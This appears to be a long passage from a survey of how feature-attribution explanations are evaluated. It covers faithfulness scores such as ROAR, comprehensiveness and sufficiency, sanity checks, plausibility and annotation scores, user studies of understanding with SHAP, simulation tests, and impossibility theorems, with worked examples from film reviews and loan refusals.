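*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tests attributions by retraining the model. Its procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every image by attribution, replaces the top t% throughout the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The score is the fall in accuracy, which should be much larger than the fall after removing the same number of pixels at random. Because the new network is trained on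 altered images, it is not tested on a kind of image it has never seen. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each level of removal, which takes a lot of computation.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on a dataset of small photographs. For three methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Evidently, a retrained network could classify the photographs just as well without the pixels these methods ranked highest.

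ROAR can miss features that the original network used. Hooker and colleagues note that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A review classifier retrained without "awful" would learn to use "terrible", so ROAR would count "awful" as unimportant even if the original classifier relied on it. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that because ROAR measures a series of new models, it reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about the original model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that a retrained network can also use the gaps left by removed pixels. If an attribution always removes the object's pixels, the shape of the hole shows where the object was.

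ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that two smooth methods scored slightly higher than its own, which matched them once its map was blurred. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared at a workshop in 2026, reports that the same bias persists in both ROAR and a related score called ROAD. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so the gain must come from how the maps are scored.

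A second reply is to use methods, described by Sarpong and Commey, that replace the removed part with samples from a generative model, which keeps the image natural. But a good generator may put back what the test was meant to remove. If the test removes a patch of snow from a snowy photograph, the generator will probably fill the gap with more snow. The wolf classifier's score then barely changes, so a map that correctly highlighted the snow is rated poorly.

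The third reply is to change the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring text in which a random share of the words, from none to all, has been masked. The model therefore processes text with missing words throughout its training, and Madsen and colleagues say that this makes such text a natural input "by construction". The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the model's developers, and the approach doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model trained in another way. It also wouldn't settle the conflict in the film review. Even if the classifier had been trained on all eight shortened reviews, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would still rank "slow" and "awful" in opposite order.

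### Planting the answer

Another way to score an attribution is to arrange matters so that one knows what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The researcher inserts words into the training data that give away the label, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the attribution ranks them near the top. If P is the set of planted features, a simple score is the share of the top k that belongs to P:

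overlap(φ) = |S_k ∩ P| / k.

Unlike words that people have marked as evidence, the planted words are known to have influenced the model.

However, the result holds only for the planted fault. A single telltale word is about the simplest thing a model can rely on, and an attribution method that finds it may still mishandle two interchangeable words. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn that the planted fault has to match the one a developer is looking for.

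Attributions can reflect some simple edits to a sentence better than others. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions to features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, rather than to input words. The study added a clause expressing a feeling to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, and checked whether attributions identified the internal features whose activity had changed. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions and 52% for deletions, with 50% expected by chance. The deletion result may be near chance because attributions divide credit among features that are active in the sentence as it stands, which leaves little information about what was removed.

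### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more basic test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the saliency map changes. What the network learned is stored in its weights, so a map that stays the same can't reflect what it learned. For a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a gradient explanation has to change with the weights. For other methods, one has to run the test to find out whether the map changes.

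Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights all at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, and then one layer at a time with the others unchanged. In a second check, they trained a network on data with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normal network. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they measured the similarity between maps by the rank correlation of the pixels, by a standard index of structural similarity between images, and by the correlation of the maps' edge patterns. The maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values from the gradient as it passes back through the network, failed both checks.

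Later work questioned how much such a failure shows. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agreed that methods which leave the gradient unaltered respond to randomisation, but found that results depend on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that they also depend on the images. In an ordinary photograph of one object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both trace the object's outline. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks trained to name only one of them. Maps from the trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those from a random network. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did plain gradients, and the paper found no reason in these checks to prefer either.

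So a failed check applies only to the combination of method, network and dataset that was tested. We learn even less from a pass. A program that scrambled the network's weights into meaningless pixel values would pass easily, because its output would change completely with every new set of weights. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, and the 2021 results show that they are necessary only when the images are suitable.

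### When methods disagree

There is no trusted score to check attributions against, and different methods often rank features differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means the same order of features, and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Sarpong and Commey think disagreement between two methods tells us something about the model only if both use the same reference input and the same way of removing features. Otherwise, it may only reflect those choices.

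Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods with similar mathematics can share the same flaw. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method on 116 of GPT-2's internal features, and found rank correlations between methods of 0.42 to 0.80. They then raised each feature in turn and measured how far the model shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The size of this shift correlated at most 0.28 with any method's weights, and none of the methods reliably predicted its direction. This test is somewhat unfair to the methods, because they explained a small classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the shift was measured in GPT-2 itself.

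Faithfulness scores are also inconsistent with one another. In a 2020 study discussed by Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular scores correlate only weakly, and that one score often ranks a method highest when another ranks it lowest. Researchers therefore can't use a score to choose between methods unless they can justify relying on that score.

### What the score takes the explanation to claim

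Shanklin and colleagues propose an explanation for why this keeps happening. They first prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same attributions in opposite orders. The proof uses three attributions for a single prediction from a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the output. Each score ranks a different attribution first.

They then write the scores in a common form. A score compares the model's output for x with its output for other inputs, assesses each comparison, and aggregates the assessments:

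Faith(e) = A over ω ~ ν of [ℓ(ω)].

Here e is the explanation, and the comparisons ω are drawn from the distribution ν. The rule ℓ determines whether the model's response supports the explanation, so choosing ℓ means deciding what the explanation is taken to mean about the model. The rule A combines many assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published scores fit this form and differ only in these choices.

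| Score | Inputs compared with x | What counts in favour of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x after a random perturbation | the weights predict the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | x with a random set of n features replaced | drops are larger where the weights of the replaced features sum to more |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the highlight | a large drop |
| Area over the perturbation curve | x with more and more top-ranked features replaced | a large average drop |
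| Prediction gap on important features | x with noise added to top-ranked features | a large change in either direction |
| Sufficiency | the highlight alone | a small drop |
| Insertion | a blurred image with more and more top-ranked pixels restored | a high average output |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | x with noise added to all other features | a small change in either direction |

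Faithfulness correlation aggregates with a correlation coefficient, and the other seven take an average.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness has so many measures because the requirement is incompletely specified. They reject two other possible reasons, that people have rival ideas of what is being measured, as they do with fairness, or that they agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors, like a set of thermometers. Everyone wants the explanation to be accurate, but an attribution doesn't make a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy. A highlight of "slow" could mean that the prediction depends on the word, which is largely true, since deleting it lowers the score by a third. It could also mean that "slow" is enough to produce the prediction, which is false. A list of weights could be a forecast of what happens when features change, a ranking,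 or just a way of picking the top few. On this account, only the use of an explanation can determine what it must be accurate about.

The paper's argument from the missing claim is strong. Its argument from the table is weaker, because Shanklin and colleagues admitted only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs. That rule excludes ROAR and would exclude any test of the network's internals, so the eight scores were bound to share one standard of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning, which suggests that researchers may disagree about the concept as well as about how to specify it.

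### Four reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) with those of an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference among the factors, and the notice lists the k factors with the largest shares.

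Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing reasons this way is the same as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains a faithfulness score, even if its designers didn't intend one. The lender should be able to justify its parts, two of which the paper examines.

One choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of granting it, which favours comparison with someone who only just qualified. The notice is also supposed to help applicants see where they fell short, and comparison with an outstanding applicant would help less. The case for using a borderline applicant is good, though the legal support is weaker than the other reasons. One example in the official commentary on the regulation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses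 the average of all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a borderline reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

The setting gives less guidance on the other choice, how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4 only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

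| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and recent inquiries, but the applicant would gain more from correcting either of the factors it left out. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would remove the largest single effect in the application.

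The alternative, ranking factors by what a single correction would achieve, fails in the opposite case. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. Neither factor then gets any credit, much as deleting only "awful" or only "terrible" hardly affects the film review. Shanklin and colleagues do not resolve this problem. Dividing joint effects avoids counting them twice, but pointing to whatever would change the result better serves the notice's purpose of helping applicants find errors. Neither the regulation nor the mathematics determines which to use. Their account proposes using the setting to choose the score, but even in its best example the setting settles only one of the two choices examined.

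### Would better scores agree?

The opposing view is that faithfulness scores are still immature. DeYoung and colleagues offered their scores as a starting point for developing better ones, and critics of ROAR hope to remove its bias towards blurry maps. On this view, scores should converge as researchers eliminate unnatural inputs, random noise and arbitrary settings.

Some of the disagreement is surely error of this kind. Shanklin and colleagues accept that two programs can approximate the same distribution of comparisons with different accuracy, and that the choice of reference input can sometimes be a matter of measurement. But the film review example has no measurement error, because all eight outputs are known exactly, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency still give opposite rankings.

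The reversal happens because the words interact. If the classifier simply added a fixed amount for each word, deleting a highlight would lower the output by the sum of the highlighted words' amounts, and keeping only the highlight would lower it by the sum of all the others. The two sums have a fixed total, so among highlights of the same size, the one with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest sufficiency. Removal and Shapley values would be identical and would have zero infidelity under every pattern of deletion. Tests that erase words rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in 2020.

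How closely better scores can agree therefore depends partly on the model. Careful measurement should bring the scores together where features contribute almost independently around a given input, and the choice of score will then matter little. It won't bring them together where features interact strongly. Consistent with this, Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to report how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input, rather than declare it faithful or unfaithful outright, since a counterexample always turns up. A credit model might be nearly additive for most applicants but strongly interactive for a few, and the lender would still have to decide what its list of reasons means for those few.

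## Plausibility: whether the attribution looks right and feels clear

A refused applicant who reads a lender's list of reasons can't run the model to check them. She can only judge their plausibility, meaning whether they make sense to her. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test plausibility separately from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes how the model made its prediction, because an explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a developer can train a program to write explanations that resemble those people write. They will probably sound reasonable, but they may not be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about current language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations behind the answer.

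Jacovi and Goldberg found that most papers don't name the quality they are testing, and that some confuse plausibility with faithfulness. One of their examples is the SHAP paper, which compared its attributions with people's own attributions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A plausible explanation makes a prediction convincing whether or not the model is right, so a designer who improves only plausibility makes the system more persuasive.

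### A horse and a watermark

Suppose a classifier learned to recognise horses from photographs taken mostly by one photographer, who puts a watermark in the corner of every picture. The classifier relies on the watermark and ignores the horse. A saliency map that highlights the watermark is therefore faithful, though it looks like a mistake. Another method highlights the horse, but only because it traces the most prominent outline in any picture. Its map looks right, and most people would probably trust the classifier more after seeing it, even though the map is unfaithful.

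The usual scores for plausibility prefer the second map too. They compare an attribution with a region that people have marked as important, which for photographs is often a box around the object. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, use two of them. The pointing game gives 1 if the pixel with the largest weight lies inside the marked region H, and 0 otherwise. The overlap score first turns the map into a highlight S by keeping only weights above some threshold, and then computes

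overlap(S, H) = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|.

In a photograph divided into 100 equal squares, the horse might cover 40. If the unfaithful map highlights 35 squares, 30 of them on the horse, its overlap is 30/45, or 0.67. It also counts as a hit in the pointing game if its highest weight is on the horse. The faithful map scores 0 on both measures.

The two scores penalise different flaws. A map that highlights only the horse's head can pass the pointing game but will have a low overlap, while a map that covers the whole horse but has its highest value at a stray point in the sky will fail the pointing game despite a high overlap.

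Language researchers compare the words an attribution highlights with the words people marked as reasons for a label. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the attribution also highlights, and token F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose an annotator marks "awful" and "terrible" in the film review. The top two words by Shapley value are the same, so F1 is 1. The top two by removal are "slow" and one of the marked words, so F1 is 0.5. The difference only shows which attribution is closer to what the annotator expected.

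*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) still applies these scores to hate speech detection because they are easy to compute and widely used, but lists several weaknesses. Token F1 ignores how much weight each word has, and it gives no credit for an equivalent word, so highlighting "terrible" when the annotator marked only "awful" scores zero. Another common score, the area under the precision–recall curve, uses the whole ranking instead of a fixed number of words. It measures how consistently an attribution ranks marked words above unmarked ones, and the Shapley values would also score higher on it here.

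### What annotation scores assume

An annotation score can measure an attribution's quality only if the model relies on the same features people do. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to scoring saliency maps against bounding boxes for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg add that explanations have to cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, while annotations reflect what people think the model should do.

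A low similarity score doesn't show why a saliency map differs from a human one. Müller, Thoß and colleagues give three possible reasons in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. The network may be using unsuitable parts of the image, the attribution method may misrepresent what the network used, or people may be wrong about which parts matter.

People can misjudge which parts of a picture help them recognise it. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues that divided pictures of scenes into 50 segments and asked people to rank the segments by importance for naming the scene. Participants ranked the segments showing the main object first, whereas the attribution method gave more weight to the surroundings. New participants then saw the segments one at a time, and needed fewer to name the scene when the segments appeared in the attribution method's order.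 Müller and colleagues suspect that people asked to rank segments may not choose the ones they use. Recording eye movements avoids this problem, although people's eyes also drift to the centre of a picture and to conspicuous details.

The fault can also lie with the attribution method. According to Müller and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that maps of people's eye movements were much more faithful to an image network than maps from four attribution methods. The network's processing was apparently close to human vision, but the attributions didn't show this.

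Bang and colleagues instead use annotation scores to check whether the model relies on the features people expect. They call the average score over a whole dataset "explanation alignment". In one experiment, they added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images in which the square's colour was specific to each digit, and another on images in which it was random. They then computed gradient maps for both networks.

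| | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Highest weight on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Highest weight on the square | 0% | 93.7% |
| Overlap with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |

On images with matching colours, the pointing game hints that the second network relies on the square, while accuracy does not. Nobody has to suspect the square beforehand, because any reliance on something outside the digit lowers the pointing game score.

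But explanation alignment has limits. It works only if the attribution is faithful, since a method that always outlined the digit would give both networks a high score. It also can't detect faults inside the marked region. If Bang and colleagues had coloured the digit, a network that relied only on colour could have scored well. And the network that relied on the digit had an overlap of just 0.294, so a developer with only one network might struggle to tell whether its score was low enough to worry about.

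### Feeling that one understands

Researchers also measure plausibility by asking people directly. In a satisfaction rating, people say how much they agree with a statement such as "this explanation is easy to understand", often on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers also ask whether the explanation has enough detail, or how willing people would be to use the system again. Müller and colleagues point out that such ratings rely on people knowing what information they need and being able to judge whether an explanation provides it.

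People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP values produce the same illusion. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk predicted by a random forest. Shading showed how much each of seven features raised or lowered the predicted risk, and participants could bring up new requests or enter imaginary ones.

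Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood how feature values interact.

| Average rating | With a moderator | Online |
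|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants knew something about the model, but much less than most of them had thought. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The online group's average final rating was also lower than its average before seeing any SHAP values.

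Only the moderated group showed the classic pattern, in which trying to explain something is enough to lower a person's confidence. The online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw their results, and most people would lower their ratings after learning they had failed a test. The experiment also can't show whether SHAP values increased real understanding, because no group took the test after seeing only the predictions. But it does show that participants' ratings were too high straight after the explanation, which is when researchers usually collect them.

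Experience with machine learning doesn't remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company examining a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, so they can be displayed directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, such as duplicate categories and badly filled-in missing values. Any expression of confusion or suspicion about a problem counted as noticing it, but participants noticed only 2.5 of the six on average. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

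For one of the problems, Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. One participant noticed the jump and admitted not knowing the reason, but concluded that it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular or freely available.

A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience then tested how closely they examine a chart. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds thought the model was ready for deployment. One participant made up a sensible story about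 education, marriage and full-time work to explain a rearranged chart.

### Clear explanations and what they leave out

People who correctly understand what an explanation shows can still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), tested this with 200 online participants in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The task involved a model that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. Each participant saw four explanations:

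- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a plot of how one person's prediction changed as two features varied
- a counterfactual explanation of one person's prediction
- the model itself, either an equation with its coefficients or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, for which the correct response was "cannot infer". All the explanations were accurate, so unfaithful explanations couldn't have caused the participants' mistakes.

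On the statements the explanations could answer, participants were right 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Their ratings of how easy each explanation was to understand followed the same order. On the statements the explanations could not answer, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues' regression implies that around 20% did so with the bar chart, which is worse than choosing among the three answers at random.

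For the bar chart, one of these statements was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The bars showed how much each feature mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Participants may have inferred the direction from what they knew about diabetes. They may even have been right about this model, but the same habit would mislead them about a model that had learned an unexpected relationship. Those who gave the wrong answer were also more confident than those who recognised that the chart didn't show the direction.

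Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more understandable explanations were also the more misleading. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, but the comparison with the model itself doesn't clearly support it, because people found the equation or tree hard to understand yet recognised its limits about as rarely as they recognised the bar chart's. The bar chart was also not a feature attribution in the sense used here, because it described the model as a whole and had no positive or negative signs. Attributions do have signs, but people can misread those too.

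### Three common misreadings

One misreading is to take the sign of a weight as the direction the prediction would move if the feature increased. Suppose a linear model lowers the risk of default by one percentage point for every extra $1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns $20,000 less than average, the SHAP value of income is +20 points. The value is positive because the applicant earns less than average, so a reader who concludes that more income raises the risk is wrong. Similarly, in the table Chromik and colleagues used, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 points, but the applicant can't infer from this what the model would predict if they had two.

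Another mistake is to assume that a weight from one case applies to every case. Xuan and colleagues note that participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions. In the film review, deleting "awful" lowers the score by 0.05, which might suggest that the word hardly matters to the classifier. In a review that contains "awful" but neither of the other two words, deleting it would lower the score by 0.50.

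People can also interpret a weight as a causal effect in the world, although the model may have learned a coincidence or an error in the data. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the participant who noticed the jump at 38 described it as an influence on income, but the researchers had created it by altering the ages. Another participant thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. These individual remarks don't show how common the mistake is, and the first may have been encouraged by the researchers' question about the relationship between age and income.

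### Why ratings might still matter

People may ignore an explanation they can't follow, however faithful it is. Two of the 11 participants Kaur and colleagues observed came to distrust or dismiss their tool because it lacked the content or clarity they expected. Müller and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people distrusted even an accurate classifier because its saliency maps made no sense to them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that people may accept a system more readily if they agree with its reasons.

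Ratings can also reflect how well people understand an explanation. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, ratings followed the same order as people's scores on what the explanations did show. Müller and colleagues had people name pictures from small highlighted parts, and found that ratings of the highlights followed much the same pattern as performance. This agreement may not hold for flawed explanations. In one experiment covered in the next section, ratings tracked performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

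Clarity therefore isn't enough to make an explanation useful. It may be necessary, but even that is uncertain. Most of the 11 participants were confused by the numbers on the charts, but they kept using them and drew wrong conclusions. One of the two who lost faith in their tool had realised that SHAP's values were easy to misread and wanted to recheck every answer. That participant would presumably have rated SHAP low for clarity, but had understood its limits better than many of the people who were satisfied with it.

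## Whether readers can predict what the model will do

People often overrate how well they understand a model, so some researchers treat understanding as an ability and test it. They use the two simulation tests from the first section: a person predicts the model's output for an input (forward simulation) or for an altered version of an input whose output she has seen (counterfactual simulation). In both tests, an explanation is useful to the extent that it makes her more accurate:

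gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model's outputs without help. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, anyone who can judge a review will match most of its outputs without knowing how it works. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed just by giving the correct label. They also made participants answer every question, so that an explanation that applied to only a few easy cases wouldn't have an advantage.

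### When the explanation gives away the answer

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, people see the explanation of the input whose output they are asked to predict. This makes the task trivial when the attributions add up to the model's output. For the film review in the first section, a reader can add 0.10, 0.292, 0.292 and 0.217, get about 0.90, and conclude that the classifier predicts "negative". She could do this without understanding the review, and it would not help her with the next one.

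Highlights can reveal the model's prediction too. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an imaginary bird detector whose saliency map covers the top half of the picture when the model detects a bird and the bottom half when it doesn't. People who saw the maps during the test would get a perfect score.

To keep explanations from giving away the model's prediction, studies usually explain one set of inputs and test people on another without explanations, so people have to learn something general about the model. Counterfactual simulation, which asks people to predict the model's output on an altered input, can show an explanation during the test as long as it explains the original input. A third option is to highlight the part of the input the model used, provided the highlight is equally likely to appear in the same place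 for either class.

A program that learns from explanations shows how much difference the leak can make. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained one to predict another model's output from an input and its explanation. With LIME, the program was right 94.2% of the time after 16 training examples and 100% after 100. Without explanations, it reached 82.3% and 85.7%. The paper compares this with the people Hase and Bansal tested, who reached 81.9% with LIME and 70.7% without. However, the program saw the explanation of the input it had to predict, while people in the forward test did not. Its perfect score may only mean that it learned to read the output from the weights, so the comparison doesn't establish that people extract only part of the information in an explanation.

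### What a perfect reader could infer

A reader might use an attribution to predict whether a model's output would rise or fall if one feature increased slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, the attribution can't guarantee a better answer than guessing. This limit applies even to a reader who knows exactly how the method works and never misreads an attribution.

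The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

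Two single-feature models can receive the same attribution from every complete method even though they respond to the feature in opposite ways. Suppose the feature x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and this distribution is the reference. The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 2 − x both output 1 at x = 1, and both have an average output of 1. Any complete method therefore gives x an attribution of 0 in both models at x = 1, but increasing x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g.

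These two models are easy to tell apart at most other inputs. At x = 1.5, for example, f gives an attribution of 0.5 and g gives −0.5. But a third model, h, equals 3x up to x = 1 and 4 − x from there on. Its average output is 2 and its output at x = 1.5 is 2.5, so its attribution there is 0.5, the same as f's.

| Model | Input | Output | Average output | Attribution | If x increases slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
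| f(x) = x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |
| g(x) = 2 − x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | output falls |
| f(x) = x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | output rises |
| h(x) = 3x, then 4 − x | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | output falls |

The attribution for h is positive because h has low outputs at values of x far below 1.5, and these outputs bring down the average. They have nothing to do with how h behaves near 1.5. One could give x any attribution by changing h far from the input, without changing how the model responds nearby.

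The theorem's other premises make this kind of construction possible. The reference must include values outside the range the reader is asking about, which it usually does, since it is often the whole training set or a black image. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave as required near the input and change slope elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, because many can represent any function made of straight pieces.

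Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in the language of hypothesis testing. The reader has some rule for deciding, from the attribution, whether the output rises or falls. Specificity is the probability that the rule is right when the output rises, and sensitivity is the probability that it is right when the output falls, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both. Always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. The theorem says that for every rule based only on the attribution,

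specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no rule can beat this kind of guessing. The same bound applies to whether the model responds to a feature at all. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this conclusion from Shapley values near zero, inferring that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

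Completeness lets a reader calculate the model's output for the input she has, so forward simulation isn't a valid test if she can see the explanation. But the explanation may not help her with counterfactual simulation, because the attributions account for the whole change in output between the reference and the input, and may not describe how the model behaves close to the input.

### What the theorems leave open

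The bound concerns the worst case among all the models a reader can't rule out. If she knows that the model is linear, she can work out the coefficient of any feature whose value differs from its average. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. Gradients can still be misleading about larger changes, because the model's slope may be different further from the input.

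A reader might also see more than one explanation. The attributions at x = 1 can't distinguish f from g, but a second pair at x = 1.5 can. The theorem is about a single explanation, so it doesn't rule out learning from a series, which most experiments ask people to do.

Someone with access to the model can avoid the problem by running it on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model responds to ten pixels that might contain a watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change. A developer could do this in an afternoon, but an applicant who was refused a loan has no way to run the lender's model.

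Attributions may also predict the behavior of trained networks better than they do in the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether increases gave a higher average output than decreases. They then tried to predict the result from the sign and size of the feature's attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

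These experiments mainly show that an attribution's sign doesn't reliably tell readers which way the prediction will move when the feature increases. They leave open how much a more careful reader could learn, because reading the sign this way is a poor rule even for a linear model. In such a model, as with the applicant's income in the previous section, the sign of a SHAP value also depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. The rule would therefore be wrong about half the time, although a reader who took the average into account could recover the coefficient. Consistent with this, integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. With the minimum as the reference, the sign would always be right in a linear model, because no value lies below the minimum.

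Most people do read attributions this way. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed SHAP values for predicted house prices to 546 people in two experiments. Two of the nine questions about each chart asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. Participants couldn't tell this from the chart, but 91% said that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes a house cheaper. If so, they were predicting how real house prices would change rather than how the model's output would.

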